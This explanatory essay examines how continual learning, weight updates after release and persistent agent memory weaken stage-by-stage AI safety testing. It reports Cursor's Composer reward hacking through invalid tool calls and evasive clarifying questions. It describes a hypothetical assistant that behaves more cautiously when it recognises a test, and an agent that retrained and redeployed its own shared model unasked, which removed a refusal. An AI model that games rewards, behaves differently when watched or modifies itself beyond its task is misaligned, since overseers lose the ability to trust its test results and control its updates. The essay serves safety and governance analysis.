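# How continual learning and persistent agents undermine stage-by-stage AI precaution

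## What stage-by-stage precaution assumes, and what can change after release

In regulation, precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone has shown that it will happen. For example, a company must test a drug before selling it, to find any dangers before patients take it. For advanced AI models, precaution usually means checks at set points, such as during training, before public release and after a major update. Under stage-by-stage precaution, a model must pass each check before it moves to the next stage.

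Gates suit the way developers have usually made language models. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Then the developer stops adjusting the weights, tests the model and releases it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford summarizes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

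After a model's weights are frozen, it learns nothing from the people who use it. A programmer can correct the same mistake a hundred times without changing the weights. Developers collect feedback in batches and use it to train a new version, which they test before releasing it to replace the frozen one.

This makes testing much easier, because the model does not change. In the process Barez describes, a government AI safety institute receives a model from its developer, tests it, and writes a report on its capabilities and risks. The developer then decides whether to release the model, though Barez doubts that the report has much influence in practice. The tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, and red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Developers publish many such results in a model card, which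 *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026) compares to a nutrition label.

Passing a test shows only that one set of weights, in one configuration, gave acceptable answers to the inputs that testers tried. Testers have always had to infer how a model will handle other inputs, and they know this inference can be unreliable. It has been much easier to infer that test results will still hold when the model is used, because a frozen model does not change in between. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems that keep learning in use, acknowledges the appeal of a fixed system, whose failures testers can catalogue in advance, but rejects it because the system gets worse at its job as the world changes.

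### CodeBot

Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Ordinarily, the developer would train CodeBot on code up to some cutoff date, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Users would work with the same weights for months, until the developer tested and released CodeBot v2. If the developer doesn't freeze the weights, they shift a little each time a user accepts a suggestion, rejects one or types a correction, and by the sixth month CodeBot has weights that no tester has examined.

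Suppose the testers did their work well and found that CodeBot refused requests for malware and explained why. It gave limited help with known vulnerabilities, along with warnings, and by default it wrote code to a recognised security standard. Barez describes three ways these findings could become outdated.

CodeBot might spend months working with security researchers, who have good reason to discuss how attacks work, and learn more about attacks than it knew when it was tested. It might also start refusing less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Users often push back against a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and in this scenario they are usually telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, a system that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in. Worst of all, CodeBot might learn to tell test-like questions from ordinary ones and answer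 the test-like ones more cautiously. Rerunning the old tests would not help then, because the score would only reflect how CodeBot behaves when it is tested.

This kind of learning can weaken refusals because safety training changes the same weights as other training. Barez points out that no partition protects the safety-relevant weights from later updates.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often any of this happens, but it shows what the old test result depended on. Barez says the procedure works because the M that the institute tests is identical to the M that users get. Identity is sufficient, but a regulator only needs the tested system and the system in use to behave alike on the matters the test covered. If CodeBot had spent its six months learning only the names of new software libraries, its weights would differ from the tested ones, but the malware result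 would still hold. Two assistants with identical weights can also behave quite differently if one of them keeps a file of notes and reads it before every job, so identical weights don't guarantee that a test result carries over.

### The argument against relying on gates alone

The case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A gate's result holds only for systems that behave like the one tested.
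2. Deployed systems now change after release.
3. Some of those changes matter for safety.
4. Existing gates do not catch them.

Therefore gates at fixed stages are not enough.

The conclusion is modest, and gates can still be useful. For example, a CodeBot that writes malware during its test should not go on sale, whatever it might learn later. Some of the premises are also much more secure than others.

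A test result holds only for systems that behave like the tested one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who said at the Davos meeting in January 2026 that machine learning students are taught early on that mixing training and testing is close to a sin. A model that keeps learning in use mixes them permanently, so earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Some drift, meaning the difference between how a system behaves now and how it behaved when someone last fully tested it, must be tolerable. How much is unclear, and Barez concedes that nobody has a mature theory of it.

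Deployed AI systems already change after release, if changes to memory count. Chatbots keep notes on their users between conversations, and coding agents write files that they read in later sessions. Examples of weights changing after release are harder to find. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, reported that the coding-tool company Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day, but that no lab had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. A few weeks later, Barez thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. Forecasts that old deserve little trust in this field, but the argument does not depend on them because memory alone is enough to make deployed systems change.

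Whether the changes matter for safety is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by product. Changes can affect a system's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, describes a danger of each kind. A model might gain the ability to carry out a cyberattack that was beyond it at release, or it might keep the same abilities but fall back into a bias that its developer had trained out of it. In the CodeBot story, the months with security researchers change a capability, and the habit of giving way to pushback is a change in propensity. Testing for capabilities requires drawing out the system's best performance, while testing for propensities requires watching it under ordinary conditions.

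The change can be unintentional. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, imagine a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations and, as a result, loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. Wilf-Townsend also allows that learning in use may amount to little more than a better memory for what the user needs. If a product changes only in this way, its old test results may remain reasonably accurate.

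The premise easiest to dispute is that existing gates miss the changes. Developers already test again before they release a new version, and they test some altered copies too. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current practice covers snapshots with extra training and snapshots without the usual safety training, which give some idea of what a determined customer could turn the model into. Monitoring also continues after release. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, and other monitors check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

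The trouble with these monitors, on Pacchiardi and colleagues' account, is that developers calibrate them on the version they released. As the system changes, a monitor may raise alarms over requests that the system has since learned to handle properly, and may miss a kind of failure that did not exist when its builders set it up. Wilf-Townsend finds a similar dependence in the law. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the computing power that went into training them, as a rough measure of ability. That figure is a poor guide to a model that gains abilities afterwards. Even so, "existing gates do not catch them" is a claim about particular gates and particular changes, and it is true of some pairs and false of others. (There is also the objection that deployed models were never truly fixed, so that continual learning changes less than it seems to.)

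### What can change, and for how long

Much of the confusion comes from using "model" for the whole product. A model turns inputs into outputs. A system, in the definition Pacchiardi and colleagues adopt, is one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects them. When a frozen model has memory, tools and a file of instructions, the system around it can still change.

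Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where adaptation takes place. They start from a frozen baseline and add three levels of continual learning, CL1, CL2 and CL3.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; every query is independent | No change | A model that answers single, separate questions |
| In-context (CL1) | The text in the context window, which is all that the model has in view at once | Until the session ends | A chat of many turns |
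| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, skill files, agents with file editors |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or the architecture of the agent | Across sessions | Weight updates during use |

By this standard hardly any product is frozen, since even a plain chatbot adapts to what its user wrote two minutes ago. But in-context adaptation ends with the session, and the next session starts with the model as tested. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026), a series of essays, defines a continual learner by updates that persist during deployment and treats learning within a very long context as a weaker form. Emphasizing persistence makes sense for a gate, because testers can run long conversations before release but have a much harder time reproducing months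 of accumulated notes.

The notation behind the levels is light. At any moment the system's output comes from a probability distribution,

p(· | z, x),

which one reads as the probability of each possible output, given the state z that the system is in and the input x that it receives. The dot stands for whichever output one cares to ask about. The state z takes in everything the system carries with it: earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, weights, settings. After each turn an update rule produces a new z from the old one, using the latest input, the system's own output and any feedback that came back. In a frozen system z keeps its starting value for ever, so the spread of possible outputs depends on x alone. In any other system the same question can draw a different spread of answers next week, or from another user's copy.

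CodeBot's testers estimated p(· | z, x) for a range of malware requests x while z had its release value. Six months later, z is different. The old estimate is still informative to the extent that the old and new distributions are close for those requests. How close they are depends on the update rule and on what users did in the meantime.

Nobody can usefully test z itself, because it is enormous, it differs in kind from one system to the next, and most of it has no evident connection to behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a system by a much shorter behavioural profile of its capabilities and propensities, by analogy with personality traits in psychology. The profile changes as the system gains experience, and they propose that evaluators study this trajectory instead of a single version.

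The profile leaves out particular facts the system has picked up, such as a customer's billing record. It also leaves out what Pacchiardi and colleagues call affordances, the tools and permissions that a deployment provides. A regulator should care about both. An agent whose abilities and habits haven't changed since testing can do new kinds of damage if someone has since given it the company's payment credentials.

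### Whose copy, how far, and who can read it

Storage and weights can change separately for each user or centrally for all users at once. If they change separately, one release turns into as many systems as it has users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end regulation aimed at models. In one of Chan's two scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In the other, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that learns about their lives. No institute could give that many systems the kind of testing that precedes a release today.

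With a pooled model, testers have only one system to retest, but a bad update reaches everyone who uses it. Agents can also pool their memory while their weights stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the series by Subramani and colleagues, gives an early example of several coding agents working on one task from a shared instruction file.

The same essay distinguishes bounded from unbounded change. With unbounded updates, an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that testers examined before release. If updates were bounded, testers could at least try to cover the versions the agent could become. It is not obvious how to set such a bound. For example, a length cap on a notes file still leaves room for a line saying that the user has authorised all security work, and that one line could substantially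 change what the agent does.

Changes also differ in whether people can read them, and this corresponds only roughly to whether the change is in memory or in weights. Notes in plain English are readable, and changes to billions of weights mostly are not. But some systems store the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classes these stores as memory and describes them as difficult to inspect or to edit fact by fact. Subramani and colleagues also allow that some weight updates could turn out to be interpretable.

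They treat all of these properties as matters of degree. They think the risks are much worse when updates are both unbounded and opaque, and worse still when many copies share opaque memories. They consider it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will release such agents to the general public, but they expect open-source ones to appear once the technique is widespread. If those are much more capable than the companies' own agents, the companies might be tempted to follow.

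### Some hard cases

A law firm gives its assistant a searchable index of documents, and the index grows every week. The system looks up relevant passages and places them in front of the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Pacchiardi and colleagues list retrieval among the storage-based methods, yet they place a system whose index updates over time partly at the parameter level, presumably because they count more than weights among a system's parameters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* keeps database text in the category of external memory wherever it turns up, and asks for more before calling the result learning. A fuller store proves nothing by its size. The paper proposes to run a matched task with the accumulated store and again with the store reset, and to take the difference in performance:

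ΔP = P(stateful) − P(reset).

To count as continual learning, a positive difference should also last over time and through further experience, adjust when the facts change, and carry over to new tasks.

The firm's index might well fail that standard, but the assistant's old safety results could still be out of date. New documents can push older ones so far down the search ranking that the assistant no longer finds them, which changes its answers on topics the new documents don't cover. If a librarian does all the uploading, the system has not learned from its own use in any sense, but its state z has still changed. A tester at a gate needs to know whether behaviour has changed, and can leave it to others to decide whether the change counts as learning.

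One-off fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a released model once more on the customer's own data and then uses it unchanged, raises a different problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude this from continual learning because it is a single deliberate act, after which the model does not keep adapting to experience. Chan calls fine-tuning a weak form of continual learning and cites it as present-day evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Both usages are reasonable. The developer's testers never examined the customer's version, but its weights stop changing once the training ends, so one new test would address the problem if anyone had a duty to run it.

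A new version from the provider is the easiest case. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it out of continual learning for the same reason, and Barez treats it as part of the old way of working, the point when one evaluation expires and another begins. Gates handle new versions well as long as the provider sends each one through. In a silent update, the provider changes the system without telling users or regulators in a way that would prompt a check, so people use the new version on the strength of a test of the old one.

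An agent that edits its own instruction file is the hardest case for definitions of continual learning. A persistent agent works through many tasks and keeps its memory between them. Such an agent might start each session by reading a file of standing instructions, which it may rewrite before the session ends. Its weights never change, so by Barez's definition it has not learned continually. Pacchiardi and colleagues would put the agent at the storage level, and Subramani and colleagues list such files among the early forms of continual learning already in use.

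The law firm's assistant retrieves a document from its index when a question calls for it, while the agent reads its instructions file before every task, so one altered line can affect everything it does afterwards. The agent might also rewrite the program that calls the model and controls which steps to take and in what order. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a change to an agent's architecture as parameter-based, so this rewrite moves the agent up a level even though no weights change. The boundary between editing instructions and editing the program is blurry, because a well-placed instruction can also determine which steps the agent takes.

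### Does memory count?

Barez explicitly excludes memory and retrieval from continual learning. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is looking the name up, and its weights don't change. Transformer compares Claude, Anthropic's model, to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who can only check his notes. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, grants that external memory aids work well but points out that the model itself stays frozen.

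Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as continual learning, and so does *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, so long as the memory improves what the agent later does. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, an agent with frozen weights improved between trials although only its memory store carried over, and the store remained useful when a different model read it. But having a memory doesn't guarantee that an agent learns well. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, found that purpose-built memory systems did worse than simply learning from the context window.

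Barez also co-authored the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which counts what his essay leaves out. The essay leaves it out because it is easier to repair. Someone can delete a harmful retrieved document, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering them precisely, which Barez compares to brain surgery and says nobody yet knows how to do reliably. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, likewise recommends memory because an operator can correct or delete an item without retraining.

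This is right about repair, and it is a good reason to prefer memory to weight changes where either would do. But a gate's test result goes out of date when the system's behaviour changes, whatever caused the change, and an operator who can delete a harmful memory must first find out that it is there. The argument about gates therefore has to include changes in memory as well as changes in weights.

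Deleting a source record also does not necessarily remove its influence from the summaries and procedures that a system has derived from it, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*. An operator might delete the conversation in which a user talked CodeBot out of a refusal, but leave the rule of thumb that CodeBot wrote afterwards in another file.

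## Models whose weights keep changing after release

When a product learns by changing its weights, what it learns is not stored in a file whose entries an operator can read or delete. Cursor, the coding-tool company, has described in some detail how its own coding model, Composer, learns this way.

### How use becomes a weight update

Cursor trains Composer by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally run the attempts in simulated coding environments. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had begun to use live sessions as well, because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully but reproduces the programmer's behaviour poorly.

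When a user asks Composer to fix a bug, it edits the code, and the user keeps the edit, undoes it, or writes back to complain. Software in the editor turns these responses into reward signals. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from sessions with the current checkpoint. A training step then uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which produces a new checkpoint. Cursor tests it, releases it if the results are good, and starts collecting data again.

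The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor says it can ship a checkpoint that often, which would be up to 144 in 30 days, but doesn't say that it always does. Speed helps the training because RL works best on data from the weights it is about to adjust. Feedback on a week-old version of Composer would partly correct habits the current version no longer has.

Cursor measured modest gains in an A/B test of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

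Composer is the closest real system to the hypothetical CodeBot, but CodeBot's weights change with every click, while each Composer checkpoint stays fixed until the next release. This difference matters for safety because testers can still examine a fixed model, though they have only a few hours to do it.

### Reward hacking, and the tests before each release

Models trained by RL often find ways to score well without doing what the reward was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer. To read files or run commands, Composer has to make a correctly formatted tool call. Cursor originally threw out sessions with invalid calls, so these calls never led to a bad score. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

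In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward, which suggests that the tests before release had missed it.

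Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users notice when their work isn't done, so each hack turns into a bug report. This argument is persuasive when the hack harms the user, but much less so for safety. A user who asks for malware and gets working malware has no reason to complain, and the eventual victim isn't in the session to give feedback.

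Before release, each checkpoint goes through a set of tests meant to catch significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues name only one, CursorBench. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The typical task needs 181 changed lines and comes with a short, vague request, and the scoring covers code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves towards the user. It looks like a good test of a coding assistant, but Jackson and colleagues mention no test of whether the new checkpoint still refuses harmful requests, though the test suites they don't name may include one.

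The technical report also makes it harder to say who is responsible for safety. Cursor builds Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, a general model with about a trillion parameters, further on code. If Cursor updates Composer 2 from live sessions too, it controls what happens to any safety training that came with Kimi K2.5, even though it did not do that training.

### How far weight learning had come by late 2026

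Composer is a specialized model. It is unclear whether any general-purpose frontier model was learning from its users in this way by late 2026, since Barez's doubts about it date from January. To update a model as often as Composer is updated, a lab would mainly have to shorten the cycle of feedback and retraining it already runs.

Research systems have gone further than products. Wen (2026) surveyed self-improving systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that they can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making later ones. Wen found no evidence yet of self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

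Two months later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model can improve itself without any training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to repair a fault that often made it run on until it hit the length limit when answering maths problems. On one problem it had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

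In each session the model wrote Python code to read and overwrite its own weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare its answers to the same problems with and without the edit, and could then submit the edit or withdraw it. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, which ordinary training uses, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning.

One of its successful edits had the form

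W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW.

W is a weight matrix through which one layer of the network produces its output. The vector u is a direction the model had found by comparing its internal activity between answers that finished and answers that ran on. The edit removes 5% of the layer's output along u. It raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved practice problems and ran eight more sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them. Two of the three edits it submitted brought clear gains, and the better one raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8%. That edit increased one type of setting by 0.5 throughout the network, after which fewer answers reached the length limit. Smaller models in the same family failed. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

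Each session started from the original weights, so the model made separate attempts at one repair rather than building on its own improvements. Still, the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single GPU and used only the kind of computation needed to run a model, so a regulator who watched for training runs or added up training compute would not have detected them. Retesting only the skill an edit targeted may not be enough either. When the model repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself using only written maths problems, the copy also recovered 83% of the original's accuracy on image tasks.

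### An agent that retrained its own model

Fan and colleagues asked their model to edit itself. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported an experiment in which an agent retrained its own model without being asked.

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system that ran two instances of the same open-weight model. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. The application got none of its test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model, but its instructions didn't mention retraining or replacing the model.

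The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and installed the new version. This changed the application, as intended, but also changed the model that later instances of the agent would run on.

Access to weights and training tools made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning, and an obvious fix in the application's own code made them less likely to. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

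Irregular also showed that, beyond making the repair, the retrained model had absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal that the model had learned. Every service and agent that used the shared model inherited the change.

The experiment doesn't show how common this is in ordinary workplaces. It used an invented language that no model had seen before, which made retraining attractive, and it gave the maintenance agent everything it needed to replace a model, which many companies would not do. The result is still a serious problem for gates. Training a model and deploying it can each be a legitimate engineering step, but here the two together produced a new model without anyone deciding to release one. A gate that applies to the developer's releases would not have been triggered.

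### Why a model can forget its safety training

Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It follows from how training works. In its simplest form, a training step moves the weights θ a short way in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the current data, L_new:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ).

The gradient ∇L_new gives the effect of each weight on that error, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model learned before. If L_safe measures how badly the model handles harmful requests, one small step changes it by roughly

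ΔL_safe ≈ −η ∇L_safe · ∇L_new.

Learning the new task makes the model a little safer if the gradients for the task and for safety broadly agree. If they conflict, the model becomes a little less safe, and nothing in the training corrects for this. Refusing to write malware is a learned behaviour, so a model can lose it just as it can forget a programming language it learned earlier.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates can erode safety even if they start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for it. A model has billions of weights, and two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the product above may start near zero. According to the paper, this protection doesn't last because the error surface is curved, so the gradient turns as the weights move and the path bends towards the directions that matter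 for safety. The paper proves that some loss of safety is unavoidable under conditions it specifies. Only experiments can show whether a given product meets those conditions.

Refusals may be unusually easy to lose. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, by teaching the model to open with a refusal. Standard remedies for forgetting don't help much, because researchers designed them to preserve skills, not safety, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on medicine, law and coding in turn, its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with no protection, and to 52.1 and 48.7 with two of these remedies.

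### What experiments on fine-tuning have found

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training. Guo and colleagues summarize early work in which 100 adversarial examples undid extensive safety training, and even standard, harmless datasets could weaken it by accident. Accidental weakening is harder to prevent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that a filter can catch openly toxic examples but tends to miss harmless-looking ones that weaken safety.

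In 2025 researchers found a stranger effect, called emergent misalignment. They trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Subramani and colleagues say this effect has many unexpected triggers, which makes it hard to know which training data would be safe.

These studies mostly looked at a single round of training. A product that learns in use goes through many rounds, and work from 2026 has begun to test the effects of repeated updates. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model, on five subjects in turn and measured its safety after each. Their safety score averages how often the model refused harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law, 43.6 after coding, 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after science.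 With their own method, which keeps updates away from the weight directions most important to safety, the model scored 81.6 after all five subjects.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small models on three harmless tasks, one after another: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. In all six possible orders, both models ended up more likely to help with harmful requests than when they started. The researchers also tried mixing 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. They either trained the model directly on the safe answers or trained it to keep its outputs on those examples close to the original model's.

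| | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| After three updates, unprotected | 68.7% | 4.0% | 33.5% | 12.3% |
| Trained on safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Trained to match the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
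| Both | 7.4% | 61.5% | 1.1% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests in the table resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. The figures for training on safe answers alone and for matching the original alone are averages over three of the six orders.

After the unprotected updates, the Llama model answered nearly six times as many harmful requests, but it also stopped refusing most of the harmless ones. It had become more compliant in general, a change that users like CodeBot's would probably reward.

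Coding tests alone could not have distinguished the safer models from the less safe ones. Mistral's score for completing code ended between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever method Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, while the share of harmful requests it answered ranged from 1% to nearly 70%.

The studies disagree on some important details. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that task order made a large difference, with their unprotected Llama model ending anywhere from 19.6% to 52.1%. Guo and colleagues found that order had almost no effect. When they mixed about 10% safety data into each round, the score still dropped to 64.8 after three subjects, whereas a similar share of safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers in the other study. The studies used different data and measures, which may explain the disagreement, but neither figure can be assumed to hold generally.

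These models are also far smaller than Composer 2, and they learned from fixed sets of examples, not from rewards based on live use, so Composer's rate of decline can't be estimated from these tables. The tables do show that harmless data does not guarantee a harmless update, and that a developer has to measure safety separately to find out whether an update is harmless.

### Losing control over the training data

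Before releasing a model, a developer chooses what the model learns from. The developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add safety training at the end. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage of safety work. If the model keeps learning after release, the users' data comes last instead. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an earlier finding that safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than when it came before.

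Subramani and colleagues compare learning in use to a new phase of training whose goal is to do well at whatever job the model has been given. Some jobs reward bad behavior. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who sell for a living often get better at manipulating others. Subramani and colleagues give the example of an AI research team that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. The team did not set out to teach deception as a general habit, but it is hard to predict what else the agent learned.

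Learning after release also weakens a protection that some developers apply much earlier, during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They filter dangerous material, such as details of weapons, out of the training text. Subramani and colleagues cite research that found this to be the strongest available defence against people who later fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. But filtering works by keeping knowledge out of the model, and a model that learns from its users can acquire that knowledge later. It can also learn about the safeguards and monitors around it, which a developer might prefer it not to know about.

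A developer could filter the new data too. In a conventional fine-tuning service, the provider can inspect the customer's whole dataset before training starts. But an attacker could feed the same material to a continuously learning model one innocuous piece at a time, which is much harder to spot. Subramani and colleagues think filtering would remain useful for shaping a model's tendencies early in training, but would offer much less protection.

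Composer's design avoids part of this problem. Cursor collects billions of tokens before each update, so it could in principle inspect the whole batch, and a single hostile user contributes very little of it. Both advantages would shrink if Cursor tailors Composer to particular organizations, another plan that Jackson and colleagues mention. Each update would then use data from fewer people, and one company's bad habits would have more influence on the model.

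### Can every update be tested?

Defenders of frequent updates can answer much of this by pointing out that each Composer checkpoint is fixed when it ships, so the developer can run safety tests on every one, just as it already runs coding tests. If a checkpoint fails, users keep the previous one. When someone finds a new way around the model's refusals, a company that updates every five hours can train against it the same day, while users of a conventional model might wait months for the next version.

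Testing every checkpoint is feasible if the tests are automatic. Guo and colleagues checked their model against 200 harmful prompts after each round of training, which took about five minutes on two GPUs. When the refusal rate had fallen too far, they spent about five more minutes on repair training. The models were small, but these steps took only a few minutes out of five hours, which leaves time for longer tests.

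A quick test detects only large changes, though. With 200 prompts and a refusal rate around 90%, chance alone moves the result by about two points, so comparing one release with the next wouldn't reveal a real decline of one point per checkpoint, and such declines can add up. The most informative tests are also the slowest. Expert red-teamers spend weeks probing a model for help with biological weapons, so they can't repeat the test 144 times a month.

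Barez suggests that developers instead check the model's internals with every batch of updates to see whether the mechanisms behind refusal have survived. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried something similar by tracking a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing. In Mistral, unprotected training and training on safe answers turned this direction by almost the same amount, yet one of the resulting models answered about 70% of harmful requests and the other answered 1%. This result suggests that such a check can reveal that something about refusal has changed, but developers still have to test behaviour to find out whether the model became more or less safe.

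Continual training does allow faster fixes. Cursor corrected its two reward hacks by changing the reward and training again. Subramani and colleagues propose a similar routine for safety, with a small amount of character training (training in the values and conduct expected of the assistant) before each daily redeployment. But a safety fix is itself a weight update and can have side effects. In the experiments on Mistral, the training that cut harmful answers to 1% also made the model refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Programmers would complain about such refusals, and if their complaints were used to set the next reward, the following updates would start to undo the fix.

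The reply therefore works best for a product like Composer, with one shared model, batched updates and a fixed checkpoint to test each time, as long as the tests cover safety as well as coding. It is much weaker for a model that changes with every conversation or that each customer trains separately, and it doesn't help at all when an agent installs a new model without anyone knowing in advance.

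## Agents that carry memory from task to task

Far more products learn through stored memory than through weight updates. Cursor has a new checkpoint to test every few hours, but when an agent learns by writing notes, the checkpoint can stay the same for months while the text the model reads before it acts keeps changing.

### How notes change what a fixed model does

mem0, a memory system for agents, works in a cycle that *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes. When new messages arrive, the software searches its store for memories on related subjects. It shows these to a language model along with the new messages, and the model writes further memories, such as a fact about the user, a correction to an older fact or a summary of the session. The software indexes them so that later searches can find them. When a related request comes in, they go into the prompt and the model acts on them.

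Because the model reads old memories while writing new ones, most of the memory store ends up in the model's words rather than the user's. In one run on a set of long conversations, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

Stored memories are part of the system's state z, so its answers can change while its weights stay fixed. A test with an empty memory covers only the starting state.

Summarizing can produce claims that nobody made. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that had processed two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. It summarized them as severance of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

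*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that a summary may omit the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

### Memory in current assistants

Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Memory is on by default for individual users. When Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, runs in the cloud, it shares this memory with ordinary chats, so a remark in a chat can affect what the agent does in a task weeks later. By default Claude does not save notes on sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves some information, such as government ID numbers.

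ChatGPT draws on a wider range of material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The older version of memory kept a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broad summary of the user's circumstances. When Gmail is connected, emails from people who have never used ChatGPT can shape its answers.

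Coding agents mostly keep their notes in ordinary text files. In Claude Code, developers write standing instructions in one file, and Claude writes its own notes in others, including corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. These notes are similar to the feedback that CodeBot learned from in Barez's example. At the start of every session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the detailed notes when it needs them. Anthropic warns that Claude treats the instructions and notes as context and may not follow them strictly, so a developer who wants to block an action has to do so in the software's settings.

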